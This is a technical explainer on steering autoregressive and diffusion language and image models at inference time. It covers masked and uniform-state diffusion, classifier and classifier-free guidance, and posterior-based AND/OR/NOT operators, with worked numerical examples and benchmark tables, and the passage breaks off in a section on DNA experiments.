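# Inference-time control in diffusion and autoregressive models: guidance, infilling and constraint satisfaction

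## How autoregressive and diffusion models generate text, and where each can be steered

Inference-time control is any change to a generative model's sampling procedure that steers its outputs while its weights stay fixed. A software company may need every chatbot answer to be valid JSON, a structured format that programs use to exchange data, and a biologist may want protein sequences with a particular function. Either could retrain the model, but retraining costs money and must be repeated whenever the requirement changes. A prompt also steers the model, but it does so by changing the input rather than the sampling procedure.

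How a model can be steered depends on how it builds its output. An autoregressive model writes a sequence left to right, drawing each token (a word or a piece of one) from a distribution conditioned on the tokens before it. Nearly all chatbots work this way. A diffusion model starts from noise or blanks and turns them into an output over a series of denoising steps. At each step it predicts the clean output from the current noisy version, then uses that prediction to update the noisy version. Diffusion is the standard method for images, audio and video, and since 2024 it has also become a serious way to build language models.

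### Writing left to right

An autoregressive model splits the probability of a text x with n tokens into a product:

p(x) = p(x₁) · p(x₂ | x₁) · p(x₃ | x₁, x₂) · … · p(xₙ | x₁, …, xₙ₋₁)

This identity holds for any distribution over sequences, so using it does not restrict which distributions the model can represent. At each step the network takes the text so far as input and outputs a probability for every token in its vocabulary. The sampler draws one token, appends it, and the network runs again.

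An autoregressive model might answer the question "When does the shop open?" with "It opens at nine every morning". With invented numbers, the model gives "It" a probability of 0.6, then "opens" 0.7, then "at" 0.9. The prefix "It opens at" therefore has a probability of 0.6 × 0.7 × 0.9 = 0.378. This value is exact, and the model already computes the three probabilities when it samples the words.

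Control methods steer an autoregressive model at the distribution for the next token. They can forbid some tokens and favour others, or extend several prefixes in parallel and drop the bad ones. They can't revise earlier tokens without discarding text, so an early error stays and everything after it builds on it. *How To Build A Modern Diffusion Language Model* (Kuleshov, Arriola and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the field, gives this problem and speed as its main criticisms of autoregressive generation.

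### Filling in masks

Masked diffusion is the simplest form of text diffusion and the basis of most open text diffusion models. It adds noise by replacing tokens with a "mask" token. For each training text, the program picks a masking rate t at random between 0 and 1 and masks each token with probability t. The network learns to predict the masked tokens from those that remain. Because t varies, the training examples range from texts with one missing token to texts that are entirely masked.

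Generation begins with the blank page. For the shop question, the sampler lays out six masks and might proceed like this, again with invented numbers:

| Denoising step | Sequence the network reads | Tokens the sampler commits |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | ▢ ▢ ▢ ▢ ▢ ▢ | "at" (0.80), "opens" (0.71) |
| 2 | ▢ opens at ▢ ▢ ▢ | "It" (0.93), "morning" (0.66) |
| 3 | It opens at ▢ ▢ morning | "every" (0.90), "nine" (0.58) |

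In step 1 the network outputs six probability distributions at once, one for each position. The sampler picks the two positions where the top token has the highest probability, here the second and third, and commits those tokens, which means they stay fixed and later steps condition on them. It discards the other four predictions and leaves those positions masked. In step 2 the network conditions on "opens at" and predicts the four masked positions again. "It" is now nearly certain, since little else fits before "opens at". The network produces all six tokens in three runs, while an autoregressive model would need six.

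The saving comes with a risk that tokens drawn in the same step won't fit together. The six distributions form a factorized prediction (called "mean-field" in papers), which treats the positions as independent within a step. When the sampler draws "every" and "nine" together in step 3, neither draw takes account of the other. This does no harm here, but two tokens that are each plausible can clash, as in Kuleshov and colleagues' example, "she sell".

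The rule for choosing which positions to fill can greatly affect accuracy. Nie, Min and colleagues (2026), in *Improved Large Language Diffusion Models*, use the confidence rule, the common default, for iLLaDA, a masked diffusion model with 8 billion parameters. This rule commits several tokens per step, anywhere in the window, and *Fast at the Frontier, Wrong at the Fallback* (2026) measures the effects of these two choices separately. On GSM8K, a set of grade-school maths problems, committing several tokens per step instead of one changed accuracy by at most two points. Committing tokens out of order had a larger effect. Samplers that filled only the leftmost open positions scored 3 to 46 points higher, depending on the model, than those that committed confident tokens anywhere. A confident token far to the right may be the answer to a sum that the model has not yet worked out. So filling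 positions in any order, which is much of what makes diffusion attractive for control, can greatly reduce accuracy on tasks that need reasoning in sequence.

### The same idea in images

For images, training adds Gaussian noise of strength σ to every pixel of a clean image x₀. The noisy image is x = x₀ + σε, where each value in ε is drawn from a standard normal distribution. The network learns to predict x₀ from x. To generate an image, the sampler starts from pure noise, moves a little way towards the predicted clean image, and repeats this at successively lower noise levels.

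The score function is the gradient ∇ log p(x) of the log-probability of noisy images at a given noise level σ. It points in the direction of pixel changes that increase the image's probability fastest. A denoiser provides the score with little extra computation, because the score equals (x̂₀ − x) / σ², where x̂₀ is the average clean image compatible with x, which the denoiser estimates. Most control methods for images add a second direction to the score, towards images that meet the condition.

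Text has no such directions, because no token lies partway between "nine" and "ten". One solution is to represent tokens as vectors of real numbers and add the Gaussian noise to those vectors. *Continuous diffusion language models* (Dieleman, 2026) describes a wave of such models in 2022, starting with Diffusion-LM, whose developers promoted it especially for controllable text. After 2023, almost all new work switched to masks and other discrete noise. Interest in the continuous approach has recently grown again, but the large open models of 2026 are discrete.

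### What control aims at

Call the condition c. It may be a hard constraint, meaning a rule that every output must satisfy, or a preference that the user only wants to make likelier. In both cases the goal is to sample from

p(x | c) ∝ p(x) · p(c | x)

The second factor measures how well a finished output meets the condition. It is 1 or 0 for a hard constraint, while a classifier might supply a number in between for a preference. The first factor keeps the output close to what the model would produce anyway. This matters because, as Kuleshov and colleagues describe, molecules optimised hard for binding to a target can look unnatural and be impossible to synthesise.

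One way to meet this goal exactly for a hard constraint is to generate complete outputs and discard every one that breaks the rule. If one output in a million satisfies the constraint, this takes about a million attempts. Practical methods therefore intervene while the output is still unfinished. To do this, they need the probability that the finished output will meet c given what exists so far, which the model does not provide directly. For a prefix, this probability is a sum over all possible continuations. With ten tokens still to write and a vocabulary of 262,000 tokens, the size that Google's Gemma models use, there are about 10⁵⁴ continuations.

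The two kinds of model expose very different information partway through generation. An autoregressive model provides a prefix whose tokens are all final, so a program can check it against a grammar. The model also gives the prefix's exact likelihood. It provides only the next-token distribution for the rest of the text, so a control method that needs more information has to run the model forward or train a separate predictor.

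A diffusion model produces a rough guess of the whole output from the first step on. Choosing the most probable token at every position gives a draft that is poor at first, but that a classifier can already score. In *How Transparent is DiffusionGemma?*, Engels, McDougall and colleagues (2026) tested how good these guesses are in Google's text diffusion model, using 800 user prompts. At each denoising step, they collected the tokens that the model gave substantial probability. Most were the token that ended up at that position or a nearby one, or a token close to it in meaning. This is encouraging for control, because a classifier that scores the draft is usually scoring something close to the final text.

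The draft comes without a cheap exact likelihood, however. If the sampler reveals six tokens one at a time in random order, there are 720 orders in which the same sentence can appear, and its probability is an average over all of them. Developers work with a lower bound instead:

log p(x) ≥ E [ (1/t) · Σ log p(xᵢ | z) ]

Here z is a copy of x masked at a random rate t, the sum runs over the masked positions, and E is the average over many such copies. A good estimate takes many runs of the network. Nie and colleagues found that the bound worked poorly even for the simple job of ranking candidate answers to multiple-choice questions. They replaced it with a score computed by revealing the candidate's tokens in order of confidence and adding up their log-probabilities. This raised accuracy on HellaSwag, a test of choosing sensible continuations, from 74.3 to 76.6 per cent. They state that the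 new score is not a likelihood either. An autoregressive model is therefore a sounder choice for any control method that has to compare partial outputs by probability.

### Which models can revise

Standard masked diffusion cannot correct its own mistakes, although diffusion has a reputation for doing so. Kuleshov and colleagues list "built-in error correction" among the key insights of their survey, but explain a few pages later that standard masked diffusion does not support it. Masking only hides tokens, so every visible token in a training example is correct, and the network never learns to change a wrong one. During generation, it leaves visible tokens as they are. In the shop example, "morning" is permanent from step 2 on, even if step 3 would have favoured "nine every day". Google's *Diffusion in Text Generation Explained* describes a filled mask as "locked in", and *Don't Settle Too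 Early* (2025) treats the inability to revise as a key limitation of mask-based models.

Some of the confusion arises because "remasking" refers to two different operations. The sampler in iLLaDA is called "low-confidence remasking", but it only leaves uncertain positions masked and never changes a committed token. True remasking turns a committed token back into a mask so that the model can generate it again with more context. Kuleshov and colleagues compare methods on MAUVE, which measures how closely generated text resembles human text (higher is better). Plain masked diffusion scored 0.04. With remasking, the score was 0.40 at 1,024 denoising steps and 0.66 at 4,096, compared with 0.76 for an autoregressive model.

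A model can also learn to overwrite committed tokens directly. LLaDA2.1, a masked diffusion model, does this with tokens it flags as probably wrong. *Targeted Remasking* (Yao, 2026) objects that this method ties finding an error to replacing it, and that a bad replacement then skews the predictions around it. Yao proposes masking the suspect position first.

Uniform-state diffusion removes the problem because any position can change at any step. It adds noise by replacing tokens with random ones from the vocabulary, so the network trains on sequences in which any visible token may be wrong and learns to assess every token. Google DeepMind's *DiffusionGemma Technical Report* (2026) gives an example, chosen by the developers, in which they asked for the value of 7 × (√(111 + 10) − 3) − 9², with the answer before the reasoning. The autoregressive Gemma 4 wrote −1, worked through the calculation,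 arrived at −25 and had to append a correction. DiffusionGemma also favoured −1 at first, then −15, and settled on −25 as the later reasoning took shape, all within five denoising steps.

Kuleshov and colleagues report that uniform-state models train more slowly and predict text less well than masked models, but sample faster and are easier to control. They are easier to control because they can revise tokens they have already generated, so a control signal that arrives at a late step can still change every token.

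### Blocks

The masked model described so far needs the length of its answer to be set before generation starts. Block diffusion avoids this requirement by generating blocks of tokens left to right while denoising the tokens inside each block together. The sampler appends each finished block to the context and starts another, until the model generates an end-of-text token. This also saves computation, because the network can store and reuse its internal results for finished blocks, as autoregressive models do.

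Diffusion's advantages for control apply only within a block. DiffusionGemma generates text in blocks of 256 tokens, called "canvases", and its technical report states that tokens from earlier canvases are permanently frozen, even with uniform-state noise. An answer of 1,000 tokens takes four canvases. If a user wants the last paragraph to take up an image from the first, the model can write the last canvas to fit the first, as any autoregressive model could, but it cannot revise the first to fit the last, because the first is already frozen. The model's rough guess of the output likewise covers only the current block, so a classifier that scores this guess cannot take later text into account. With blocks of 16 tokens, or roughly a dozen English words, the same answer takes 63 blocks, and control over the text as a whole is hardly different from control over an autoregressive model.

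Even within a block, the order in which tokens settle is less free than the mechanism allows. In *Neither Parallel Nor Sequential*, Asaria, Salomone and Gandhi (2026) tracked when DiffusionGemma settles each token and found a partial tendency to go from left to right. The tendency was stronger for groups of tokens than for single tokens, and nearly absent for JSON. They also found that the model's confidence predicted correctness in maths but not in factual recall, so a sampler that commits tokens by confidence does not guard against confident errors when the model is recalling facts.

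### The models in late 2026

Kuleshov and colleagues set out how three open families are built:

| | LLaDA | Nemotron Diffusion | DiffusionGemma |
|---|---|---|---|
| Noise | masks | masks | random tokens (uniform-state) |
| Block size in tokens | 32 | 16 | 256 |
| Rule for choosing positions | highest confidence | highest confidence | limit on total entropy |
| Revision | remasking, learned self-correction | remasking, learned self-correction | built in |
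| Parameters | 8–100 billion | 3–35 billion | 26 billion |
| Starting point | trained from scratch | autoregressive models | autoregressive Gemma 4 |

NVIDIA developed Nemotron Diffusion, and Inception developed Mercury 2, a commercial model that outsiders can use only through its interface, so they cannot alter its sampler. iLLaDA is the successor to the original 8-billion-parameter LLaDA. Nie and colleagues trained it from scratch on 12 trillion tokens. Before instruction training, it averaged 63.9 on their benchmarks, against 63.3 for Qwen2.5 7B, an autoregressive model from 2024. After instruction training, it trailed Qwen2.5 7B by 67.1 to 77.1. They attribute this gap largely to reinforcement learning, which Qwen2.5 had received and iLLaDA had not. No diffusion language model has yet had the parameters, data and computing power of the leading autoregressive ones.

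DiffusionGemma, which Google announced on 10 June 2026 (O'Donoghue and Flennerhag, 2026), is the best documented of these. Each canvas starts as 256 random tokens. In every denoising step, the network predicts all positions and the sampler draws a token for each. The sampler then goes through the positions from the lowest entropy (the most certain) to the highest, keeping tokens until their summed entropy reaches a fixed budget, and replaces the rest with new random tokens. The network also receives its own previous predictions as an extra input, so information about a position carries over even when its token is replaced. The loop stops when the predictions are confident and no longer change, or after 48 steps. It takes about 12 steps on average.

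The technical report compares the result with Gemma 4 of the same size. Because DiffusionGemma can still write left to right, there is also a comparison of the two procedures on identical weights. All scores are with the models' reasoning mode on:

| | DiffusionGemma, denoising | DiffusionGemma, left to right | Gemma 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2026 (competition maths) | 69.1 | 84.2 | 88.3 |
| GPQA Diamond (graduate-level science) | 73.2 | 79.8 | 82.3 |
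| LiveCodeBench (programming) | 69.1 | 71.4 | 77.1 |
| GSM8K (grade-school maths) | 96.3 | 96.6 | 96.7 |
| IFEval (following explicit instructions) | 97.4 | 97.2 | 98.7 |
| Tokens per second, one user | 1,479 | 204 | 303 |

Denoising is nearly five times as fast for a single user, even though Gemma 4's figure of 303 already includes a technique that drafts several tokens ahead. It scores slightly lower on easy tasks and much lower on hard maths. Generating left to right with the same weights recovers fifteen of the nineteen points lost on AIME, though part of that gain may be due to length, since the left-to-right answers were also longer on average. Denoising is faster only on lightly loaded machines. From about 32 simultaneous requests, Gemma 4 generates more text on the same chip. vLLM's *DiffusionGemma* (2026), a post by the developers of a widely used program for running language models,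 reports a lower denoising speed of 1,008 tokens per second on the same type of chip, still about 2.6 times that of the faster autoregressive baseline.

The technical report contains little about control. It has no experiments with infilling or with guidance, the standard method for pushing a diffusion model towards a condition. The part headed "Structured and Constrained Outputs" gives two examples, extracting data as JSON and repairing a Python program, but these show that predictable text converges faster, in two or three denoising steps. Nothing in the sampler prevents an invalid bracket. The Sudoku result isn't evidence of inference-time control either, because the released model solved none of the puzzles and reached 84.4 per cent only after the developers had fine-tuned it on Sudoku, which changed its weights.

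The programs that run the model supply few of the missing controls. SGLang, another of these programs, rejects any request that includes a JSON schema, a regular expression or a grammar, or that tries to change the probability of particular tokens, according to its documentation page *DiffusionGemma*. It accepts a temperature setting but ignores it. In the NVIDIA forum thread *Community Docker adds support for DiffusionGemma*, a contributor warned that asking vLLM for structured output frequently crashed it. A determined developer can build these controls, because the weights are open and the sampler is replaceable, but someone who only sends requests to an SGLang server can control little beyond the prompt.

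## How guidance is computed in each kind of model

Guidance changes a model's predictions during generation so that the final output is more likely to meet a condition c. Classifier guidance uses a second network that recognises c, while classifier-free guidance compares the generative model's own predictions with and without the condition. Both methods began in image diffusion, and both follow from Bayes' rule.

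### Classifier guidance for images

The goal p(x | c) ∝ p(x) · p(c | x) applies equally to a noisy image x halfway through generation. Taking logarithms turns the product into a sum, and taking the gradient removes the unknown constant, which does not depend on x:

∇ log p(x | c) = ∇ log p(x) + ∇ log p(c | x)

The term ∇ log p(x) is the score, which the denoiser provides. The term ∇ log p(c | x) is the direction in pixel space that most quickly raises a classifier's probability for c, and backpropagation computes it. At each denoising step, the sampler runs both networks on the current image and moves it along the sum of the two terms.

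Dhariwal and Nichol (2021), in *Diffusion Models Beat GANs on Image Synthesis*, used a classifier's gradient to steer large image diffusion models toward a requested class, an idea others had proposed earlier. The classifier had to judge half-finished images, so they trained it on labelled photographs with the same kind of noise added as for the diffusion model. When they left the gradient unscaled, following Bayes' rule exactly, the classifier gave the finished images a probability of about 50 per cent for the requested class, but the images did not look like members of it. Multiplying the gradient by a constant above 1 fixed this and raised the probability to nearly 100 per cent.

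The guidance strength, γ, is the constant that multiplies the gradient of log p(c | x). The result is the gradient of log p(c | x)^γ, so the sampler now targets p(x) · p(c | x)^γ. Suppose the classifier gives c a probability of 0.9 for one image and 0.45 for another. The factor p(c | x)^γ is then twice as large for the first image at γ = 1, and about 1,000 times as large at γ = 10. A high guidance strength therefore concentrates the samples on images for which the classifier gives c a high probability, and reduces their variety.

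### Guidance without a classifier

Ho and Salimans (2022), in *Classifier-Free Diffusion Guidance*, raised two objections to guiding a diffusion model with a classifier. First, it requires an additional network, which usually has to be trained for the purpose because existing classifiers have never seen noisy images. Second, following the classifier's gradient resembles an adversarial attack, in which small pixel changes fool a classifier without changing what a picture shows. Guided images might then score well on quality measures that themselves rely on classifiers, without being any better.

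Their method replaces the classifier using Bayes' rule again. Since p(c | x) ∝ p(x | c) / p(x), the classifier's gradient is the difference between two scores, and the guided score becomes

∇ log p(x) + γ · [∇ log p(x | c) − ∇ log p(x)]

One network can supply both scores. During training, the program randomly replaces the condition with a blank label, so the network learns to predict with and without it. During generation, the sampler runs the network twice per denoising step and combines the results. The score depends linearly on the predicted clean image, so the same formula works on pixels. If the network predicts a brightness of 0.5 for a pixel without the condition and 0.6 with it, γ = 2 gives 0.7. A value of γ = 0 ignores the condition, γ = 1 gives ordinary conditional sampling, and larger values exaggerate the difference between the two predictions. Ho and Salimans write the strength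 as w, where γ = 1 + w.

The derivation holds only if both scores are exact. A neural network's outputs need not be the gradient of any probability, so the difference between two such outputs may not correspond to any classifier. Ho and Salimans therefore present Bayes' rule as the inspiration for their formula rather than a proof of it.

### From gradients to tokens

Text diffusion needs a different calculation because tokens have no gradient. Bayes' rule still applies, so the sampler can multiply the probability of each possible next state by p(c | state) and divide by the sum of these products. But a sequence of L positions with a vocabulary of N tokens has N^L possible next states, which is too many to add up. Two groups found ways to avoid computing this sum in 2024.

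Schiff, Sahoo and colleagues (2024), in *Simple Guidance Mechanisms for Discrete Diffusion Models*, treat the positions as independent within a denoising step, as the model's factorized prediction already does. The sampler then normalises each position separately, over N tokens. For classifier guidance, the new probability of token v at position i is proportional to

p(v) · p(c | current draft with v at position i)^γ

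Computing this directly takes one run of the classifier for every vocabulary token at every position. With DiffusionGemma's blocks of 256 tokens and vocabulary of 262,000, that would be 67 million runs per denoising step. Schiff and colleagues use the classifier's gradient instead. The classifier receives each token as a vector with a single 1 and zeros elsewhere, but it can also process fractions, so it has a gradient with respect to these numbers. One forward and one backward pass then give an estimate for every possible replacement at once.

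Nisonoff, Xiong and colleagues (2024), in *Unlocking Guidance for Discrete State-Space Diffusion and Flow Models*, avoid the independence assumption by treating time as continuous. Each position keeps its token for a random period and then jumps to another, at a rate that the model predicts. Two positions never jump at exactly the same instant, so only L · (N − 1) + 1 outcomes are possible at any moment, counting the one in which nothing changes. For the rate R of a jump from state x to state x′, Bayes' rule gives

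R(x → x′ | c) = R(x → x′) · [p(c | x′) / p(c | x)]^γ

If replacing a word raises the classifier's probability from 0.2 to 0.4, the replacement becomes twice as frequent at γ = 1 and four times as frequent at γ = 2. Nisonoff and colleagues use the same gradient shortcut, which matched the quality of the full calculation in most of their tests.

Both groups also derive a classifier-free version. Schiff and colleagues apply it to token probabilities:

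log p_γ(v | c) = γ · log p(v | c) + (1 − γ) · log p(v) + constant

Guidance adds scores for images. For text, it adds log-probabilities, which is equivalent to multiplying probabilities. Nisonoff and colleagues combine the conditional and unconditional rates in the same way.

### The same arithmetic from left to right

The token formulas apply unchanged to an autoregressive model's next-token distribution. The classifier version is FUDGE, which Yang and Klein introduced in 2021. They trained a classifier on prefixes, each labelled according to the finished text, to estimate whether the full text will have the desired attribute. At each step, the sampler uses the classifier to score the prefix with each candidate token added, then multiplies that score by the language model's probability for the token. Schiff and colleagues describe their classifier guidance as an adaptation of FUDGE to diffusion.

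Sanchez and colleagues extended classifier-free guidance to ordinary language models in *Stay on topic with Classifier-Free Guidance* (2023). The sampler runs the model with and without the prompt, then combines the two sets of log-probabilities. The model needs no special training because it can already continue a text with or without a prompt.

Suppose a model has to complete "She ordered a glass of" and the condition is that the text should be about wine. With invented numbers for three candidate tokens:

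| | "Merlot" | "water" | "juice" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Probability without the condition | 0.3 | 0.3 | 0.4 |
| Probability with the condition | 0.6 | 0.3 | 0.1 |
| Classifier's probability of a text about wine, given this token | 0.8 | 0.4 | 0.1 |
| Guided probability at γ = 2 | 0.79 | 0.20 | 0.02 |

For classifier-free guidance, the sampler squares each conditional probability and divides by the unconditional one. This gives 0.6² / 0.3 = 1.2 for "Merlot", 0.3 for "water" and 0.025 for "juice". Dividing each by their sum, 1.525, gives the bottom row. For classifier guidance, the sampler multiplies each unconditional probability by the square of the classifier's value, which gives 0.192, 0.048 and 0.004. Normalising these gives the same three probabilities because the classifier's values here are exactly consistent with the model's probabilities, which would not be true of a separately trained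 classifier.

The calculation is the same for autoregressive and diffusion models. One difference is the text the model conditions on to produce the probabilities. An autoregressive model conditions only on "She ordered a glass of". A masked diffusion model may already have filled in "from the vineyard" further to the right, which would raise the probability of "Merlot" before guidance is applied.

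The models also differ in whether a later step can change a sampled token. If the sampler draws "juice", an autoregressive or standard masked model keeps it, while a uniform-state model applies guidance to the same position again at the next step and will probably replace it. Kuleshov and colleagues note that remasking similarly lets masked models replace earlier tokens.

### Guidance can also change the speed

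The formula by Nisonoff and colleagues adjusts rates, which determine both when a position changes and what it changes to. Rojas, Lai and colleagues (2025) showed in *Improving Classifier-Free Guidance in Masked Diffusion* that the sum multiplies the rate at which masks disappear. In the wine example, the sum is 1.525, so the position would fill 1.525 times as fast as it should. The sum is at least 1 whenever γ is above 1, and it grows with γ, so stronger guidance fills the text faster.

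Schiff and colleagues' formula behaves the same as Nisonoff and colleagues' when the denoising steps are tiny, but differs when they are large. With the wine numbers, a step that would fill the position with a probability of 50 per cent without guidance fills it with a probability of 65 per cent under Nisonoff and colleagues' formula and 60 per cent under Schiff and colleagues'. Filling masks too early is harmful because the sampler then chooses more tokens in the same step, while there is still little context.

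Rojas and colleagues divide by the sum before applying the rate, so that guidance affects only which token appears. This one-line code change improved their results on both images and text. Samplers that fix in advance how many tokens to commit per step, such as LLaDA's, avoid the problem because their speed does not depend on the rates.

### Mixing before or after adding noise

Guidance for images and guidance for text aim at different distributions, although they look like the same formula applied to different quantities. In *Online Class Posteriors for Interpretable and Controllable Discrete Diffusion*, Koulischer, Van De Velde and colleagues (2026) trace the difference to whether mixing happens before or after noise is added. Mixing means multiplying the conditional distribution, raised to the power γ, by the unconditional distribution, raised to the power 1 − γ.

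Guidance for text mixes the distributions of clean data before noise is added, while guidance for images mixes the noisy marginals (the distributions of all images at a given noise level) separately at each level.

A single token with two possible values, A and B, is enough to show that the order matters. Suppose A has a probability of 0.9 with the condition and 0.5 without it, and that the noise replaces the token with a random one half of the time. At γ = 2:

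| | Clean probability of A | Probability of A after noise |
|---|---|---|
| Mix first, then add noise | 0.99 | 0.74 |
| Add noise to each distribution, then mix | – | 0.84 |

Adding noise averages probabilities, and the product of averages differs from the average of products. So in image guidance, the mixed marginals at different noise levels are not noised versions of a single distribution over clean images. The finished images need not follow p(x) · p(c | x)^γ, the target distribution in the derivation of guidance.

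For text, Koulischer and colleagues prove that adding log-probabilities does give the right denoiser for the mixed clean data. Let q(x_t | x₀) be the probability that noise turns the clean text x₀ into the current state x_t. The correct denoiser weights each x₀ by q(x_t | x₀) times its mixed probability. Because the exponents γ and 1 − γ add up to 1, q can be split between the two factors:

q(x_t | x₀) · p(x₀ | c)^γ · p(x₀)^(1−γ) = [q(x_t | x₀) · p(x₀ | c)]^γ · [q(x_t | x₀) · p(x₀)]^(1−γ)

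Up to a constant, the bracketed terms on the right are the model's predictions of x₀ with and without the condition, which gives the guidance formula.

This proof treats x₀ as a whole sequence, whereas text diffusion models make a factorized prediction and apply guidance to each position separately. *What Exactly Does Guidance Do in Masked Discrete Diffusion Models* (He, Rojas and Tao, 2025) solves the guided process exactly for very short sequences, assuming a perfect model and infinitely small steps. The guided process samples the mixed distribution when the sequence has one token, but not when it has two.

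A two-word example shows why. Suppose "red wine", "red ale", "pale wine" and "pale ale" are equally likely without the condition. The condition raises "red wine" to 0.5, rules out "red ale" and leaves the other two at 0.25. Mixing the probabilities of whole phrases at γ = 2 gives "red wine" a probability of 0.67. A sampler that fills in the first word first produces it with probability 0.5, because "red" and "pale" are equally likely with and without the condition, so guidance doesn't change the choice between them. If the sampler fills in the second word first, the probability is 0.72. An autoregressive model always fills in the first word first, so it has the same limitation. For real texts, then, guidance only approximately samples the mixed data distribution in both kinds of model.

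In the one-token case, He and colleagues also show that tokens occurring only in the desired class keep their proportions to one another and gain probability at the expense of tokens that other classes share. If the classes have no tokens in common, guidance has no effect at any strength.

### Tracking the class during generation

The two predictions used in classifier-free guidance also contain an estimate of how likely the unfinished output is to meet the condition. This probability is called the class posterior. Koulischer and colleagues update it after every change to the text:

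log p(c | text so far) = log p(c | text before) + log p(change | c) − log p(change)

In the wine example, suppose the class posterior is 0.4 before the sampler chooses the next word. "Merlot" is twice as likely with the condition as without it, so choosing it doubles the posterior to 0.8. "Juice" is a quarter as likely with the condition, so choosing it reduces the posterior to 0.1. These values match the classifier's in the table, but computing them requires only the two predictions and no classifier. The update is Bayes' rule, so it also works for an autoregressive model's prefix.

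For masked diffusion with exact predictions, the estimate is exact because the current text still contains every token that the sampler has revealed. For uniform-state diffusion, it is exact only if the transition probabilities come from a sampler that precisely reverses the noising process. Koulischer and colleagues confirmed both results on artificial sequences of red and blue tokens, where they could calculate the true posterior. With trained models, they used a different sampler that they found more stable, although it does not guarantee an exact estimate. The raw estimate also tended to be noisy and overconfident, so they multiply each update by a factor τ below 1 and sometimes add a small constant.

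For text, they asked LLaDA-8B-Instruct for encyclopedia-style sentences about a topic such as beverages. They compared its predictions under a prompt that asked for a subtopic, such as wine, with those under a prompt that excluded it. Over 1,000 samples for each topic, the tokens with the largest effects made intuitive sense. For wine, "cabernet" raised the log posterior by 1.3 and "syrup" lowered it by 5.5. For cheese, "Swiss" raised it by 1.4 and "yogurt" lowered it by 6.8.

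In four tests with two or three possible subtopics each, the subtopic with the highest posterior at the end of generation was the correct one in 95 to 99 per cent of cases. These tests were chosen to have clearly separate classes, which open-ended text rarely has. On antibody sequences, where the classes differ strongly, a few tokens were enough to identify the class almost perfectly.

### Combining conditions with AND, OR and NOT

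Koulischer and colleagues use the class posterior to combine conditions. Their AND operator multiplies the predictions for the individual conditions, which again means adding log-probabilities. With uniform-state noise, the product needs a correction because each prediction already uses the current token at a position as evidence, and multiplying two predictions would count that evidence twice. Masked noise doesn't need this correction because a mask gives no evidence about the token beneath it.

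Another proposed version of AND mixes noisy marginals, as image guidance does, by adding the rates for the two conditions. Its derivation is weak because it treats a rate as a multiplier on the probability of a single state, when rates also bring in probability from other states. The formula is therefore at best a heuristic.

The OR operator averages the conditional predictions, weighting each by its class posterior. If the text is twice as likely to be about wine as about beer, the prediction for wine gets twice the weight. For this operator, averaging before adding noise gives the same result as averaging after. A simpler way to get the same distribution is to choose one condition at random at the start, in proportion to how common each is, and generate with that condition alone.

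The NOT operator is the most useful, because it produces a distribution for which the model has no ready-made prediction. Let π be the current class posterior of the unwanted class c. The new probability of token v is

p_NOT(v) = p(v) − π / (1 − π) · [p(v | c) − p(v)]

The same formula works for rates. It resembles classifier-free guidance with a negative sign, except that the strength, π / (1 − π), changes during generation. If wine is now the unwanted subject, the three candidate words get these probabilities:

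| Posterior π | Strength | "Merlot" | "water" | "juice" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.28 | 0.30 | 0.42 |
| 0.40 | 0.67 | 0.10 | 0.30 | 0.60 |
| 0.50 | 1.00 | 0.00 | 0.30 | 0.70 |

The formula barely changes the model's predictions when the text is unlikely to be about wine, and pushes them away from "Merlot" more strongly only as that becomes more likely. A fixed negative guidance strength would apply the same push to every text, including those that were never going to mention wine.

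The formula relies on a good estimate of π. If the estimate in this example rose to 0.6, "Merlot" would get an invalid probability of −0.15. Overestimating π can cause this, although the exact posterior never does. Adding log-probabilities avoids the problem because normalisation always produces valid probabilities.

Guidance may also come too late to prevent the word that reveals the class, because the posterior changes only after a token has appeared. Koulischer and colleagues call this a shortcoming. It matters most in standard masked diffusion, where a word cannot be changed once it has appeared.

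### Tests of the NOT operator

On the artificial sequences, the outputs of all three operators converged to the correct distribution, which is known for these sequences. The next test used MNIST images of handwritten digits, with each of the 784 pixels as a token. The researchers told a small uniform-state model to avoid one digit, then measured image quality and how often that digit still appeared. At the same image quality, the digit appeared less often with the NOT operator than with fixed negative guidance. The operator's strength was highest at the start and then fell roughly exponentially, which suggests that the first pixels largely determine the digit.

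For text, LLaDA had to write about a topic while avoiding one subtopic, on a benchmark called Cognac. The model received no instruction to avoid the subtopic except in the row marked "prompt":

| | On topic, subtopic avoided | Subtopic mentioned | Off topic or malformed |
|---|---|---|---|
| No control | 70% | 23% | 7% |
| Prompt that rules out the subtopic | 79% | 10% | 11% |
| Fixed negative guidance | 81% | 6% | 13% |
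| NOT operator | 79% | 8% | 14% |

The margins of error are one to three percentage points, so the results of the three control methods are hard to tell apart. The NOT operator reduced violations by 15 points, but correct answers rose by only 9 because more outputs became unusable. The paper recommends fixed negative guidance for text because it has one setting to tune, while the NOT operator has three. A prompt is simpler still for models that can follow written instructions.

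The antibody test gives a stronger reason to use the NOT operator. The model had learned human antibody sequences from seven gene families of very unequal size: the largest makes up 44 per cent of the data and the smallest 0.5 per cent. The task was to generate sequences while leaving out one family. The quality measure is the Fréchet protein distance, which compares the generated sequences with real ones from the other families (lower is better):

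| | Common families: still present | Common families: distance | Rare families: still present | Rare families: distance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No control | 27.8% | 0.174 | 3.2% | 0.007 |
| Fixed guidance, tuned on common families | 1.3% | 0.104 | 0.2% | 0.326 |
| Fixed guidance, tuned on rare families | 18.6% | 0.084 | 1.7% | 0.020 |
| NOT operator, one setting for both | 1.0% | 0.074 | 1.6% | 0.010 |

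If the guidance strength is fixed, a value that removes a common family will badly distort the output when the target is rare, and a value that suits rare families will leave most of a common family in place. The NOT operator's initial strength instead depends on π / (1 − π), where π starts at the family's share of the data. The push against the largest family therefore starts about 160 times as strong as the push against the smallest, without separate tuning.

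## What guidance achieves and where it fails

Guidance can be used with both autoregressive and diffusion models, but many researchers think it works better with diffusion. Kuleshov and colleagues argue that a controlled model must balance natural-looking output against the desired property, and that diffusion tends to balance them better because it can keep changing the whole output. In *The Diffusion Duality, Chapter II*, Deschenaux, Gulcehre and Sahoo (2026) go further and call uniform-state diffusion the preferred choice for guidance, ahead of both autoregressive and masked models. Both papers rely on the same set of experiments, by Schiff and colleagues.

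### DNA, molecules and images

Schiff and colleagues trained an autoregressive, a masked and a uniform-state model on the same data and steered all three with the same formulas. The DNA test used genomes from ten species, with one token per nucleotide. Each model generated 64 sequences of 32,768 tokens for each species under classifier-free guidance. The researchers then used one classifier to predict the species of each generated sequence and another to distinguish generated sequences from real ones.

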